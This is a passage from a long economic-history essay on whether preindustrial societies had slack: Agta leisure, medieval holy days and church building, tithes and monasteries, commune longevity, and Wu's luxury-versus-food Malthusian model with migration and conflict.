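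The Agta of the Philippines allow a fairer comparison, because camps of the same people differ in how much they forage. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* reports that foraging made up from 19.5% to 100% of work outside the camp in the ten camps with time records. Mark Dyble and colleagues found in 2019 that Agta adults had less leisure in camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work, mainly because women worked more outside the camp. The same year, Rahul Bhui, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich compared several small-scale societies with industrial countries. They found that men worked longer where they were more involved in markets, but women worked long hours everywhere.

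The Agta are an imperfect model of life before farming, because some of their leisure depends on having farmers nearby. They trade about 28% of their foraged food by weight, usually for rice, and get about three times as many calories in return.

Farming can spread even if it makes people work harder. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that settled Agta mothers, who farm more, have about 7.7 children, while mobile mothers, who forage more, have 6.6. If the same share of each group's children survived and kept their parents' way of life, the settled group would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 30 generations, or 750 years. The extra births may come from staying in one place rather than working harder, but the mobile group, which has more leisure, would still eventually become a small minority.

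### Whether the rest was slack

Some rest was a physical need. Voth discusses a theory by Herman Freudenberger and Gaylord Cummins that people kept so many holy days because they were short of food and had to save energy. This could be true of hungry times, but it does not explain the fifteenth century, when people worked least even though a day's wage bought an unusually large amount of food. If people in 1800 could work about 300 days a year, people in 1450 probably did not physically need most of their extra days off.

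Rest may also have made people work better, but the treatment of servants suggests that at least some rest reduced output. If rest had raised output enough to make up for the lost working time, masters who hired servants for the whole year should have wanted to give them more, although masters can misjudge their own interests. Servants instead seem to have had less rest on Sundays than day labourers.

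So fifteenth-century labourers probably had a good deal of slack, and harder-working families could not have displaced them quickly. A family that worked 300 days a year instead of 200 would earn 50% more. If such families spent all the extra income on necessities, and births and deaths responded to income as in the earlier festival example, with c = 0.01, they would need about 1,100 years to grow from 1% of the population to half.

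Most of this leisure disappeared much sooner, because population growth pushed wages down relative to prices. A labourer in 1616 had to work far more days to buy the same basket of goods than his great-grandfather had in 1536. Leisure that depends on high wages can therefore vanish within a few generations, even if no one outcompetes the people who enjoy it.

Sunday rest lasted through all of this, but its survival is weak evidence of slack because neighbouring villages kept it too. Holy days offer a slightly better comparison because countries cut them at different times: England in 1536, the Netherlands in 1574, France in 1666 and Austria in 1754. Austria kept its extra holy days for more than two centuries after England gave up its own. Either a state could withstand the lost work for that long, or the holy days did not reduce work by much.

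## What art and religion cost, and whether they paid for themselves

The Church told people to rest on holy days and also took a share of what they produced. It used this income to put up buildings, copy books, and feed priests and monks who mostly did not farm.

### How much went into churches

In 2020 Eltjo Buringh, Bruce Campbell, Auke Rijpma and Jan Luiten van Zanden published a survey of 1,695 churches in England, France, Germany, Switzerland, the Low Countries and Italy. They used each church's size and architectural historians' dating of its construction to estimate how much church building each region did between 700 and 1500.

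Church building per person rose after 1000, rose sharply in the twelfth century and stayed high in the thirteenth. It levelled off by 1300 and fell steeply during the famine and the Black Death. The recovery after 1400 was mostly in the Low Countries. In Italy, building per person tripled between about 1060 and 1120, but after the Black Death it was about half its 1300 level.

*Church Building in the Middle Ages* (van Zanden, 2020) uses figures on church building as an indicator of how well the economy was doing. They show when people built more, but not what share of their income they spent on it. An earlier version of the study (Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues, 2017) leaves open whether so much building helped a poor economy or burdened it.

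Worker counts give a rough idea of the share of labour that went into building churches. In *The Economic Legacy of Gothic Cathedral Building*, Owen cites H. Thomas Johnson's estimate that England's cathedrals and other great churches employed at most 1,315 labourers a year on average between 1100 and 1400, less than 0.5% of adult men. Northern France built about six times as many great churches in a third of the time, so it needed about eighteen times as much labour a year. France had a little over four times England's population, and Owen concludes that church building employed about 2.5% of French working men around 1200.

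Owen's estimate is probably too high, because it starts from the full half percent. If three in ten people were adult men, 1,315 labourers were only about 0.2% of the men in a country of 2.2 million. Starting from 0.2% gives France a little under 1%. But Owen divides by the population of all of France, which understates the share for the north, where most of the building was. A figure between 1% and 2% for the north seems reasonable.

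Individual cathedrals were cheaper than they look. Hein (2020), in *The Cathedral and the Starship*, reports Wim Vroom's finding that between 1395 and 1527 Utrecht spent about as much on its cathedral each year as 81 unskilled workers earned. Castles, palaces and fortifications cost far more.

### Tithes, monasteries and books

The Church's regular income was much larger than its building costs. Farmers owed it a tithe, or a tenth of what they produced. According to History Today, farmers usually left the whole crop in the field until the parson could check that his tenth was fair. When a farmer in Barrow, Suffolk, carried off nine of every ten heaps and left the tenth, a court ruled against him.

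The tithe took a tenth of the harvest but more than a tenth of a farmer's income, because he had to save some grain for seed. If he harvested four bushels for every bushel he sowed, he gave 0.4 bushels in tithe and kept one for seed. The tithe therefore took 0.4 of the 3 bushels he could otherwise have eaten or sold, or about 13%. Not all of this went to parish priests. *Managing tithes in the late middle ages* (Dodds 2005) describes tithes as an important resource for monasteries.

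Monasteries also owned a lot of land. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) sometimes puts their share at a third of England, but elsewhere includes cathedral and parish church land in that third. It also reports that Church and Crown together held 25–35% in 1436, so the monasteries alone must have held less. If they had a fifth of the land, and rents made up a quarter of national income, they received about 5% of that income. Yet only 10,000 to 12,000 monks, friars and nuns lived in England and Wales in the 1530s, according to The Tablet's review of James Clark's *The Dissolution of the Monasteries*. That was less than half a percent of the population.

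Tang China had a similar class of people. In 845, the emperor Wuzong closed most of the empire's Buddhist monasteries. He listed in his edict more than 4,600 monasteries with 260,500 monks and nuns, probably less than 1% of the population, along with 150,000 slaves and vast amounts of good land. Wuzong had reason to exaggerate because he was justifying a seizure, but even half these numbers would be large.

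Books are the other religious product that historians can count. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimate that Western European book production grew by about 1% a year from the sixth century to the eighteenth. At that rate, output multiplies by 2.7 every century, while DeLong estimates that technology improved by 4% a century. Historians can only guess how many manuscripts have been lost. Buringh and van Zanden corrected for places and periods with few surviving books, and Our World in Data notes that they consider their estimates conservative. They attribute the growth before printing largely to the spread of towns, universities and monasteries. Many of these books were useful, such as the law books a lawyer needed to earn a living, but a monastery could have farmed its land without a decorated psalter.

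### What the spending might have been for

Historians and social scientists have explained this spending in several ways, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| It was slack | People spend more when they have more to spare, and those who spend less gain no decisive advantage |
| It helped rulers rule | Rulers pay for it or protect it, especially when their power is new, and stop when they can get support more cheaply |
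| It showed wealth or loyalty | It has to be expensive, and people drop it when they find a cheaper proof |
| It held groups together | Groups that demand more of their members last longer |

More than one of these can be true of the same building. A bishop might build a huge church to impress his rivals, while the townspeople who gave money for it hoped to get into heaven.

Church building followed prosperity. *Holy Growth* (Salvo and Weisdorf 2026) covers more than 50,000 Italian church buildings, with their ground areas and founding dates, though many of the dates are estimates. Between 1328 and 1861, a lasting rise of 1% in income per head was associated with about 1.7% more new church area, though the plausible range is about 0.2% to 3.2%. A lasting rise of 1% in population was associated with about 1.5% more.

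Crowding raises rents and lowers wages. The great boom in church building came while Europe's population was growing, and the slump came after the plague, when labourers were better off. If ordinary people's spare income had paid for the churches, building per person should have risen after 1350. It fell instead, which suggests that much of the money came from landowners. But building may also have fallen because half the population had died and the survivors already had churches big enough for everyone who used to live there.

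Building also stopped when money ran out. Hein found that most periods of active work at Canterbury, Osnabrück and Utrecht lasted between 1 and 30 years, with gaps of up to about 40. We would expect this pattern if people paid for cathedrals out of whatever they could spare, because a town can leave a tower unfinished for a generation but has to repair a hole in its defensive wall much sooner.

### Rulers, bishops and frightened donors

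In the decades around 1100, England's new Norman rulers built churches at one of the highest rates per person of any country in the period. In southern France, church building rose in the fourteenth century while it fell everywhere else, perhaps because the Church was celebrating its victory over the Cathars, a heretical movement. Both cases fit the idea that rulers built churches to strengthen their hold on people they had just defeated.

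Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, describe how religious authorities gave rulers legitimacy in exchange for control over resources. After 1517, Protestant preachers could offer a German prince legitimacy too, so he no longer had to let the Catholic Church control as many resources. Cantoni and colleagues find that a massive amount of resources then moved from religious to secular uses. This is good evidence that at least some of the earlier spending had bought political support, and that princes had given up a lot for it.

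But rulers did not pay for most cathedrals. Hein reports that, according to Vroom, most of the money came from ordinary believers in the long run, while bishops and their clergy mattered mainly at the start. The Church raised the money by displaying relics and selling indulgences, which were supposed to shorten a soul's punishment after death. Owen considers this a kind of compulsion, because people gave partly out of fear of hell.

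A donor who bought an indulgence thought it far more valuable than food, but it did not help him survive or have more children. It was therefore slack in the strict sense, unless his gift also won him respect or help from his neighbours.

People also used cathedrals to meet, do business and settle disputes. A large plain hall would have served most of these purposes, so these uses explain why a town wanted a big building better than they explain why it wanted a spire.

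### Whether strict religion helps groups last

The most direct test of whether religion holds groups together comes from America. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records on 83 nineteenth-century communes. Members worked together and shared what they produced, so everyone was tempted to let the others do the work. Many communes also restricted what members could do or required them to take part in rituals. Sosis and Bressler counted these demands and compared them with how long each commune lasted.

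Demands can help by keeping out people who don't mean to contribute. Suppose living in a commune is worth 10 a year to someone who plans to avoid work. If he would pay 25 to avoid its unpleasant initiation, joining is worthwhile only if he can stay for more than two and a half years. Someone who expects to stay for life will readily accept the same initiation. The initiation works only because it is unpleasant, so making it milder would defeat its purpose. *Why aren't we all hutterites?* discusses William Irons's version of this theory, in which rituals are a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment.

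According to a report on the results in The Economist, quoted on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, a secular commune's yearly risk of breaking up was as much as four times that of a religious one. If, for example, a religious commune had a 5% chance of dissolving each year and a secular one had a 20% chance, about 60% of the religious communes would survive ten years, but only 11% of the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more of their members also lasted longer.

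Secular communes that demanded more of their members lasted no longer than those that demanded less, which is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. As the biologist David Sloan Wilson points out, religion plays no special part in that version, so a strict secular commune should have lasted as long as an equally strict religious one. Perhaps people put up with hard rules only if they believe that God wants them to.

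The study also included only 30 religious communes, and nobody assigned their rules at random. People already devoted to each other may have accepted stricter rules and would have stayed together anyway. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, looked at 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after allowing for size, age and whether the commune owned its land. But if religion helps communes grow larger and older, allowing for size and age would hide part of its effect.

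The communes also differed from medieval villages in that members could leave and outsiders did not attack them. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that religion that looks wasteful can help a group cooperate, but it doesn't show how much of its tithe a village recovered through better cooperation.

### How people without children kept their numbers up

Monks and nuns are a difficult case for the argument that thriftier competitors take over. They used land that could have fed families, and they were not supposed to have children. Even so, monasteries lasted more than a thousand years in Europe and longer in Asia.

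Monasteries lasted because they recruited other people's children. A monastery with 30 monks who each stay 30 years needs one new monk a year. A district of 6,000 people with 33 births per thousand has about 200 births a year. If half of those children survive to adulthood, about 50 of the survivors are men, and the monastery needs only one of them a year.

Families had financial reasons to send children to monasteries and convents. A landowner with four sons could divide his estate among fewer heirs if one became a monk. In Renaissance Florence, convents asked for much smaller dowries than husbands did, so a father with several daughters could save money by sending some to be nuns. Wealthy founders also benefited. Heldring and colleagues write that a family that gave land to a monastery had the right to stay there and expected the monks to pray for it. About 600 English monasteries were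 founded in the century after 1066.

Selection against families who gave children to the Church would have been very slow. If they lost 2% of their children this way, and no brother or sister had more children as a result, other families would have a 2% advantage per generation. At that rate, as calculated earlier, a group that starts at 1% of the population needs 5,800 years to become half of it. The custom could also persist without monks having descendants, because a boy could grow up admiring monks he wasn't related to.

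Celibate orders also had little effect on population. Long after the English convents had closed, many English women still never married.

### When kings took the land

A king who wanted their land was a much greater threat to monasteries than families who had more children. Henry VIII had the monasteries' income surveyed in 1535, and between 1536 and 1540 Parliament gave him all their land. He first meant to keep it and collect the rents, but he needed money for a war with France and soon began selling it, usually for twenty times its yearly income.

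English kings had long worried about monastic land. Laws of 1279 and 1290 restricted gifts of land to monasteries, because the Crown lost its feudal dues when a monastery became the owner. During the Hundred Years War, kings closed priories that depended on French monasteries. In the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey dissolved about twenty religious houses to pay for an Oxford college and a school. Rulers in Sweden, Germany and Switzerland also took monastic property in the early sixteenth century.

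Monks could not fight off a king, so they kept their wealth only while he believed that taking it was wrong or dangerous. Revolt was a real danger. In 1536 tens of thousands of people in northern England joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, a revolt partly meant to save the monasteries, and Henry VIII defeated them. The revolt shows that the monasteries had loyal supporters, and its failure suggests that Henry valued that support less than the monasteries' land.

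Luxury survived the seizure, but the surplus that paid for it passed to new owners. Many monastic estates went to gentry, who could spend the rents on country houses and portraits. Farmers still owed tithes, some now to laymen who had bought the right to collect them.

In China, Emperor Wuzong complained in his edict against the monasteries that when even one man does not farm, someone goes hungry, and that monks and nuns all relied on others for food and clothing. This is close to Alexander's argument, and Wuzong had the power to act on it. But he died in 846, and his successor let the monasteries reopen. They never regained all their wealth, though the empire could evidently support them again.

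France kept its monasteries until 1790, about 250 years longer than England, and for much of that time it was the stronger military power. This shows that a large state could keep its monasteries through centuries of war with neighbours who had closed theirs. It does not show that monasteries didn't weaken France at all, because France also had several times as many people as England.

### What the surviving buildings leave out

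Visitors to a medieval town today see its cathedral but not the huts most people lived in, and they tend to forget how long the cathedral took to build. If a society puts 1% of its labour into stone churches for 300 years, and the churches last, they will contain three years of the whole society's work. The builders can then seem to have cared about little else, even though 99% of their labour went elsewhere.

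Even among churches, the grand ones are better documented. Bernstein points out in *Show Some Decorum* that scholars developed their methods to study great churches, which have documents and famous patrons, and that these methods work poorly for the thousands of parish churches most people used. Salvo and Weisdorf warn that older buildings are less likely to survive, and that wars and earthquakes destroyed more of them in some regions than in others.

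The record also leaves out most art that took few resources to make. Songs disappear when people stop singing them, and carved wood rots. The surviving monuments therefore make preindustrial people look more extravagant than they were, and many of the pleasures they could most easily have are missing from the record.

Song, decoration and festivals cost people very little. People can sing while they spin or reap. If decorating a pot adds a tenth to the potter's time, and a household spends 1% of its income on pots, decoration costs the household about 0.1% of its income. Festivals cost more, but less than the value of the food served, because the guests would have eaten something that day anyway. In November, many families killed animals that they could not feed through the winter, so a feast used meat that would partly have spoiled. English parishes also held "church ales", where they sold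 beer to raise money for repairs, so some festivals made a profit.

### Which of it was slack

Unless songs, stories and ornament helped people in some way, they easily pass the test for slack, because a rival who gave them up would have gained almost nothing.

Great churches probably pass this test too, at least in part. Some of the spending strengthened rulers, attracted pilgrims or gave towns a place to meet. But northern France put perhaps 1–2% of its labour into great churches for a century, far more than England did, and did not fall behind as a result. Bishops and towns may have gained status by competing to have the tallest spire, but they could not have expected a spire to feed more people or stop an army.

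Parish religion is more likely to have paid for itself. Worshipping together gave villagers regular chances to settle quarrels and notice who needed help, and the communes suggest that shared religion can make cooperation last. People also valued it for other reasons, and might have kept it even if it had no practical benefit. But the tithe took a tenth of what farmers produced, which was a high price for these benefits. The law required farmers to pay it, so their payment doesn't show that they thought it was worth it.

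The monasteries' income was the largest clear case of slack. Many English monasteries lived on their rents for more than 400 years, and these rents paid for a life of prayer that gave nobody a military advantage. The monks lost the rents within five years because the king decided he wanted the money, not because they were outcompeted by thriftier neighbours or families with more children.

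## Why luxuries could grow without raising the population

Better music does not feed anyone, so it should not raise the population. The textbook Malthusian model can't allow for this, because it combines everything people consume into one quantity, income, and assumes that more income always means more births and fewer deaths. Clark simplifies in this way because people before 1800 consumed mostly food, shelter and clothing. Over thousands of years, however, the simplification matters a great deal, because population growth cancels the gains from better farming but need not cancel those from better music.

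Caplan made much the same point informally when he said that the price of fun can keep falling. Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, turns it into a model with two goods, bread and flowers. Other economists had also divided the Malthusian economy into two sectors, such as agriculture and industry in Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf's *The Determinants of Subsistence Income in a Malthusian World* (2010). Wu asks what happens if one sector improves faster than the other for a very long time.

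### What makes something a luxury

Wu compares what a little more of a good does for a person's welfare with what it does for population growth:

luxuriousness of good j = (∂U/∂Eⱼ) / (∂n/∂Eⱼ)

Here U is welfare, n is the growth rate of the population, and Eⱼ is the amount of the good each person consumes. Suppose a shilling's worth of beef and a shilling's worth of oats please a labourer equally, but the oats add twice as much to population growth. Then beef is twice as luxurious as oats. Luxury is relative, so beef still counts as subsistence compared with diamonds. The textbook model is the special case where every good has the same ratio, so anything that raises welfare also raises population growth.

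Wu thinks the ratios differ because things that help one person have descendants may not help the group grow. A man who brings flowers may win a wife, but he wins her from another suitor, and the village has no more children than before.

A luxury in this sense is therefore not always slack. If women will only marry men who have flowers, a man can't give them up and still have a family, even though the village could feed more people if all the men gave them up together. A song a man sings to himself while ploughing is both a luxury and slack.

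### How welfare can rise while food stays the same

Let f be the food and z the luxuries that each person consumes, and suppose that welfare is

W = f^(1−b) · z^b

where b is the share of preferences on luxuries. With b = 0.5, welfare is the square root of f times z. People with these preferences put a share b of their land and labour into luxuries. If crowding reduces output per person as in the earlier square-root example, then

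f = (1 − b)A / √N and z = bB / √N

where N is the population, A is productivity in growing food, and B is productivity in making luxuries. Dividing one by the other gives

z = f × b/(1 − b) × B/A.

Only food affects population growth in this model. The population grows when food per person is above some level f* and shrinks when it is below, so in the long run f equals f*. Putting this into the formula for welfare gives

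W = f* × (b/(1 − b))^b × (B/A)^b.

Since f* and b don't change, long-run welfare depends only on B/A, raised to the power b. It grows at b times the difference between the growth rates of B and A. (While food productivity keeps improving, people eat slightly more than f*, but by a constant margin that does not affect the growth rate.)

The table shows the long-run effects of some improvements when b is 0.5 and f* is 50.

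| Change | Population | Food per person | Luxuries per person | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (A and B both 10,000) | 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Luxury productivity rises 20% | 10,000 | 50 | 60 | 54.8 |
| Food productivity rises 20% | 14,400 | 50 | 41.7 | 45.6 |
| Both rise 20% | 14,400 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Better farming makes people worse off in the end. At first each person has 60 units of food, and welfare rises to 54.8. Then the population grows by 44%, which brings food back to 50 units each. The growth also leaves less land per person for making luxuries, so everyone has fewer of them than before. Each family still gains by using the new method, whatever its neighbours do. Wu thinks this happened when foragers took up farming and ended up with less leisure and a less varied diet.

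Small differences in growth rates compound. Suppose food productivity grows 0.05% a year and luxury productivity 0.1%. With b = 0.5, welfare grows 0.5 × 0.05%, or 0.025% a year, which raises it about 28% in 1,000 years and about twelvefold in 10,000. After 10,000 years, each person would have about 148 times as many luxuries as at the start and hardly any more food. Wu also simulated a world of a hundred regions with these growth rates and random ups and downs. When nobody moved between regions, average welfare rose about tenfold in 10,000 years.

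A stronger taste for luxuries has a similar effect, but it reduces the population. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, people grow less food, and their numbers fall from 10,000 to 6,400. Each survivor then has as much food as before and 75 luxuries instead of 50. Wu calls luxury "socially free" because the harm falls on people who die or are never born.

This matters for Alexander's argument that competition removes whatever does not help to compete. A village that puts a share b of its land and labour into luxuries supports (1 − b)² times as many people as one that makes none. With b at 0.1 this is 81%, the same as under Clark's king who wastes a tenth of everyone's income. The formula does not depend on how productive the villagers are at making luxuries. If they keep putting a tenth of their land and labour into music, they can go from drums to an orchestra without any further loss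 of population. Competition may reduce the share they put into music, but it does not favour bad music over good music that uses the same resources.

### Which goods raised the population

Economists usually test Malthus's theory by comparing births and deaths with real wages. Wu instead looked at how much of each kind of good English wages could buy in the three centuries before 1800. When meat and other pasture goods became more affordable, population growth barely changed. When grain became more affordable, population growth rose a lot. Almost all of this effect came from barley and oats, which poor people ate, rather than from wheat. Barley and oats made up only about 10% of the English economy. If Wu is right, people could have got better at producing the other 90% without the population growing much.

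The result is somewhat uncertain because bad weather can raise the prices of wheat and barley together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The difference may also reflect who ate each grain. Wheat keeps a child alive as well as barley does, but families who could afford wheat were less likely to be short of food.

Goods from overseas make a clearer comparison. *Sweet diversity* (Hersh and Voth, 2011) uses prices and how quickly people took up new goods to work out what tea and sugar were worth to them. It estimates that by 1800 the average Englishman would have given up 10% or more of his income to keep both. Wu cites an earlier version, which values tea, coffee and sugar together at 16% to 20% of income. Allen and Weisdorf's basket leaves these goods out, so it misses this gain. Sugar is not a pure luxury, though, because it is high in calories. The estimates also leave out the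 harm the sugar trade did to the enslaved people who grew the cane.

Potatoes and maize mostly increased the population. Wu reports that Nunn and Qian attribute about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900 to the potato. Wu also cites Shuo Chen and James Kung, who attribute 18% of China's population growth between 1776 and 1910 to maize and find that it had no significant effect on economic growth. Ireland's population had grown quickly on potatoes and was extremely poor by the time of the famine of 1845.

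But Nunn and Qian find that potatoes made towns grow too. Townspeople live on food that farmers grow but don't eat, so potatoes may have fed more weavers and potters as well as more farmers. If so, potatoes also increased the supply of some luxuries, which the simple model does not allow for.

If population growth holds down food but not luxuries, we should also find places where people could afford similar amounts of food but very different amounts of everything else. Wu cites wages that Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta collected for 1750–99. A day's wage bought about 7 kilograms of grain in both Vienna and southern England. But it was worth 3 grams of silver in Vienna and 8.3 in England, so the English worker could buy far more of any traded good that cost the same silver in both places. However, food was not equally affordable everywhere, since a day's wage bought 9.6 kilograms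 of grain in Antwerp and 2.3 in India. Differences in customs and disease could explain some of this gap.

### Why living standards did not climb for millennia

If luxuries escape the Malthusian check, it is puzzling that ordinary people did not slowly become rich. World population rose from several million when farming began to almost a billion by 1800. Wu calls this a thousandfold increase, but those figures imply something closer to a few hundredfold. If population grew 400-fold, the square-root rule implies that food productivity rose 20-fold, and luxury productivity must have risen about as much for welfare to stay level.

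The two growth rates did not have to match exactly. If luxury productivity had risen 40-fold instead, welfare would have grown by only 41% over the whole period. But nothing in the model keeps them even this close.

Wu expects luxury productivity to grow faster than farm productivity, for several reasons. Nature limits farmers more than weavers. A craftsman could keep a new method secret and profit from it, while a farmer with a new crop gained little when others copied him. Adam Smith observed that workshops can divide up their work more finely than farms can. If crafts need less land than farming, crowding hurts them less, so living standards would rise even if both kinds of technology improved equally fast.

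These reasons apply to cloth and pottery better than to prayer, music and personal service. A song for three voices needed three singers in both 1300 and 1700. A luxury that takes only labour does not become scarcer per person as the population grows, but it becomes more plentiful only if people find a way to provide it with less work. The same is true of a day of rest. If preindustrial luxury consisted mostly of people's time, there is less growth in luxuries to explain.

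Some of the progress may also have gone to the rich. Everyone in Wu's model is identical, but real landowners spent a much larger share of their income on luxuries than labourers did. Wu cites Philip Hoffman and colleagues, who found that luxuries became cheaper relative to basic goods in Europe between 1500 and 1800, which widened the gap in real incomes. DeLong's view that elites grew richer before 1500 while the typical person did not would fit this pattern.

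Another answer is that living standards did rise. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) also uses a model in which population depends on food but people enjoy a second good. Dutta and colleagues argue that revised income figures show much more variation between times and places than economists used to believe, so it is a mistake to assume long-run stagnation. In a 2014 version of the abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), they say that the belief in flat growth rests largely on measures of food production. If so, the evidence for stagnation comes largely from the one good that should stay constant under the model. They add that technology brought more comfort to rich and poor alike, and that Malthus conceded this possibility in his later work.

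Wu, who co-wrote that article, takes the other side in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*. Wu accepts that incomes fluctuated more than the older figures suggested, but sees no lasting upward trend. On this view, Rome and Song China were rich because their markets helped manufacturing more than farming, and they could have stayed rich for as long as those markets worked well. The usual Malthusian explanation is instead that the population had not caught up yet.

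The evidence cannot settle this over a thousand years. The worked example predicts a rise of 28% in that time, but the two estimates of average income in the Roman Empire that Milanovic used differ by more than a factor of two. The prediction is much easier to reject over 10,000 years, because it is hard to believe that a labourer in 1800 had 148 times the luxuries of the first farmers, especially if leisure counts as a luxury. So Dutta and colleagues may be right that there was some growth, but it was probably much slower than in the example, and that slower growth still needs an explanation.

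Wu rejects three explanations before settling on another. People might have evolved to live on former luxuries, as some northern Europeans did with milk, but evolution is slow, and some luxuries, such as candles, could never become food. The two kinds of technology might have kept pace because each depended on the other in just the right way, but Wu sees no reason to expect this. Or people might value luxuries such as diamonds only because others lack them. That could explain why wealth fails to make people happier, but not why most people went without useful goods.

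Wu's own answer is that migrants and conquerors spread food technology more readily than luxury technology. This would hold back only luxuries that outsiders also want, which Wu calls "universal". Wu calls luxuries that only one culture values "provincial". A warm house attracts people from anywhere, but few people would move to another country for its hymns. Provincial luxuries could therefore have kept growing. Wu thinks this may reconcile the two papers, because economic historians have mostly measured universal luxuries.

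## Whether war and migration removed luxuries

The spread of food techniques that Wu describes could have held luxuries back in two ways. Migrants could have peacefully diluted luxury techniques wherever they settled, or armies could have destroyed the places with the most luxuries.

### Why people leave places with plenty of food

Imagine many identical villages like those in the earlier two-good example, where each person has 50 units of food and 50 of luxuries. One village discovers how to grow twice as many flowers on the same land. If nobody could move there, each person there would have 100 units of luxuries and still 50 of food. But people from the other villages move in, and crowding reduces each person's food and luxuries until life there is no better than anywhere else. If people care equally about the two goods, each person ends up with about 35 units of food and 71 of luxuries.

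A population can't replace itself on 35 units of food. With c = 0.01, as in the earlier illustration, deaths in the flower village exceed births by about 0.35% a year. Migrants make up the difference, so the village stays the same size.

The migrants also bring their own methods. Let s be the natural logarithm of the flower village's lead in luxury productivity, and let b again be the share of preferences on luxuries. Newcomers then make up a fraction bcs of the village each year. Wu assumes that their methods displace the villagers' methods in proportion to their numbers, which reduces the lead by bcs × s. If the villagers' own discoveries add g a year,

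ds/dt = g − bcs²

and the lead stops growing at s = √(g / (bc)). With g at 0.05% a year, b = 0.5 and c = 0.01, s is about 0.32, so the village ends up 37% ahead of its neighbours and stays there. More inventive villagers would get further ahead, but their lead would stop growing too.

Tastes can fade in the same way. If girls in one village start to expect more flowers from their suitors, people there grow more flowers and less food, and have fewer surviving children. Newcomers who care less about flowers move in to make up the shortfall, and the taste weakens unless they adopt it.

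### How much growth migration can cancel

Wu then considers two villages whose luxury techniques improve unevenly, with random ups and downs. Whichever village is ahead attracts migrants, who drag its techniques back, while the village behind loses nothing. Average welfare therefore rises in the long run only if luxury productivity would otherwise outgrow food productivity by more than

0.39 × (bc)^(1/3) × σ^(4/3)

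a year, where σ is the typical size of the random changes. Wu sets b at 0.5, c at 0.1 and σ at 2%, which gives a threshold of 0.078%. World population grew by about 0.1% a year between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, so by the square-root rule food productivity grew by about 0.05%. Luxury productivity could then have grown by up to 0.128% a year, about 2.5 times as fast, without raising average welfare.

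Wu's value of c is ten times the one in the illustration above, but the difference has less effect than its size suggests. With c = 0.01, luxury productivity could still grow 1.7 times as fast as food productivity, and with c = 0.003, roughly the lower English estimate, 1.5 times. This is because villages drift further apart when fewer people move, so each migrant's methods differ more from the local ones. The size of the random changes, σ, matters more. If σ is 1% and c is 0.01, luxury productivity could grow only 1.3 times as fast, and nobody knows how much luxury techniques varied in ancient villages.

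In the simulation of a hundred regions described earlier, average welfare rose tenfold in 10,000 years when nobody moved. Wu also ran it with slow migration, in which about 1% of people a year would leave for a neighbouring region that was twice as well off. When newcomers' methods displaced local ones even if the new methods were worse, the upward trend disappeared, as it also did when only 0.1% would leave. Population grew faster than it had without migration, because migrants spread better farming.

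Peaceful migrants usually wouldn't make their hosts forget a better method, so Wu tried another version of the model in which people adopt a method only if it is better than the one they already use. Migration still favours food. A region that improves its farming becomes crowded and sends out people who know the new method. A region that improves its luxuries attracts people instead, so nobody leaves to spread the improvement. In this version, though, average welfare rose for about 20,000 years before levelling off.

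This is a problem for the theory, because farming was only about 12,000 years old in 1800. In that version welfare rose by more than 25% in 3,000 years, which is growth by Wu's own test. If migration had been peaceful, and the growth rates are about right, ordinary people should have been getting richer throughout the history of farming. To explain why they didn't, Wu needs people to have lost techniques, which seems much more likely in an invasion.

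### What records of migration show

The best evidence that people moved in the direction Wu describes comes from towns. According to figures from Jan de Vries, the towns of northern Europe grew by 0.32% a year between 1600 and 1650, although deaths exceeded births by 0.33%. Migrants equal to 0.65% of the urban population must therefore have arrived each year. The 1881 census shows a similar pattern in England and Wales, where most agricultural counties had a net loss of people from migration and most other counties had a net gain.

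Wu admits that there are hardly any data on migration between distant regions, the kind that matters more for the theory. Town records also don't show that migrants made townspeople worse at producing luxuries. A farm boy apprenticed to a silversmith learned the trade from his master, and the master didn't lose any skill by teaching him. Trade also weakens the effect of migration, since people who can buy flowers from the next village have less reason to move there.

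Migration can spread luxuries rather than remove them if newcomers adopt their hosts' customs. In *Anti-Malthus*, Levine and Modica (2013) discuss a model by Jeffrey Ely in which people move to places with more efficient institutions, which spreads those institutions. They doubt this was common, and think institutions have spread more often through invasion than through people moving in with welcoming neighbours.

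### Why a smaller population can be stronger

Levine and Modica imagine a region divided into many plots of land, which societies win and lose in conflicts. Luck plays a part, but a society is less likely to lose land if it has more free resources, meaning what remains for state power after subsistence, work incentives, transfers and elite consumption. In the very long run, the society with the most free resources per plot holds the whole region most of the time, provided that its members have no reason to break its customs and that it tries to expand. A society that only defends itself never recovers the land it loses, so peaceful societies slowly disappear, a little as they would among Carlsmith's locusts.

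A large population does not guarantee a large surplus. Suppose N people together produce 100 × √N units, and each needs 5 units to survive and raise enough children to replace the population.

| People | Output | Output per head | Needed for subsistence | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 20 | 125 | 375 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 225 | 1,500 | 6.7 | 1,125 | 375 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 0 |

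A Malthusian population grows to 400 and eats everything it produces. If these people stop farming to fight, they starve. The surplus is greatest at 100 people, where one more person would add 5 units of food, the amount each person needs. A population below 100 would be richer per head but would have a smaller total surplus to spend on soldiers.

Levine and Modica assume that a society can hold its population at the size that makes it strongest by limiting marriage or births and punishing violators. A ruler could also hold it there with taxes. If he takes a share t of output, the population settles where √N = 20 × (1 − t), and he collects 2,000 × t × (1 − t). He collects the most by taking half. He then has 100 subjects, who each produce 10 and keep 5, and together pay him 500. So a population can be far below the Malthusian maximum, which is 400 here, while its people still live at subsistence.

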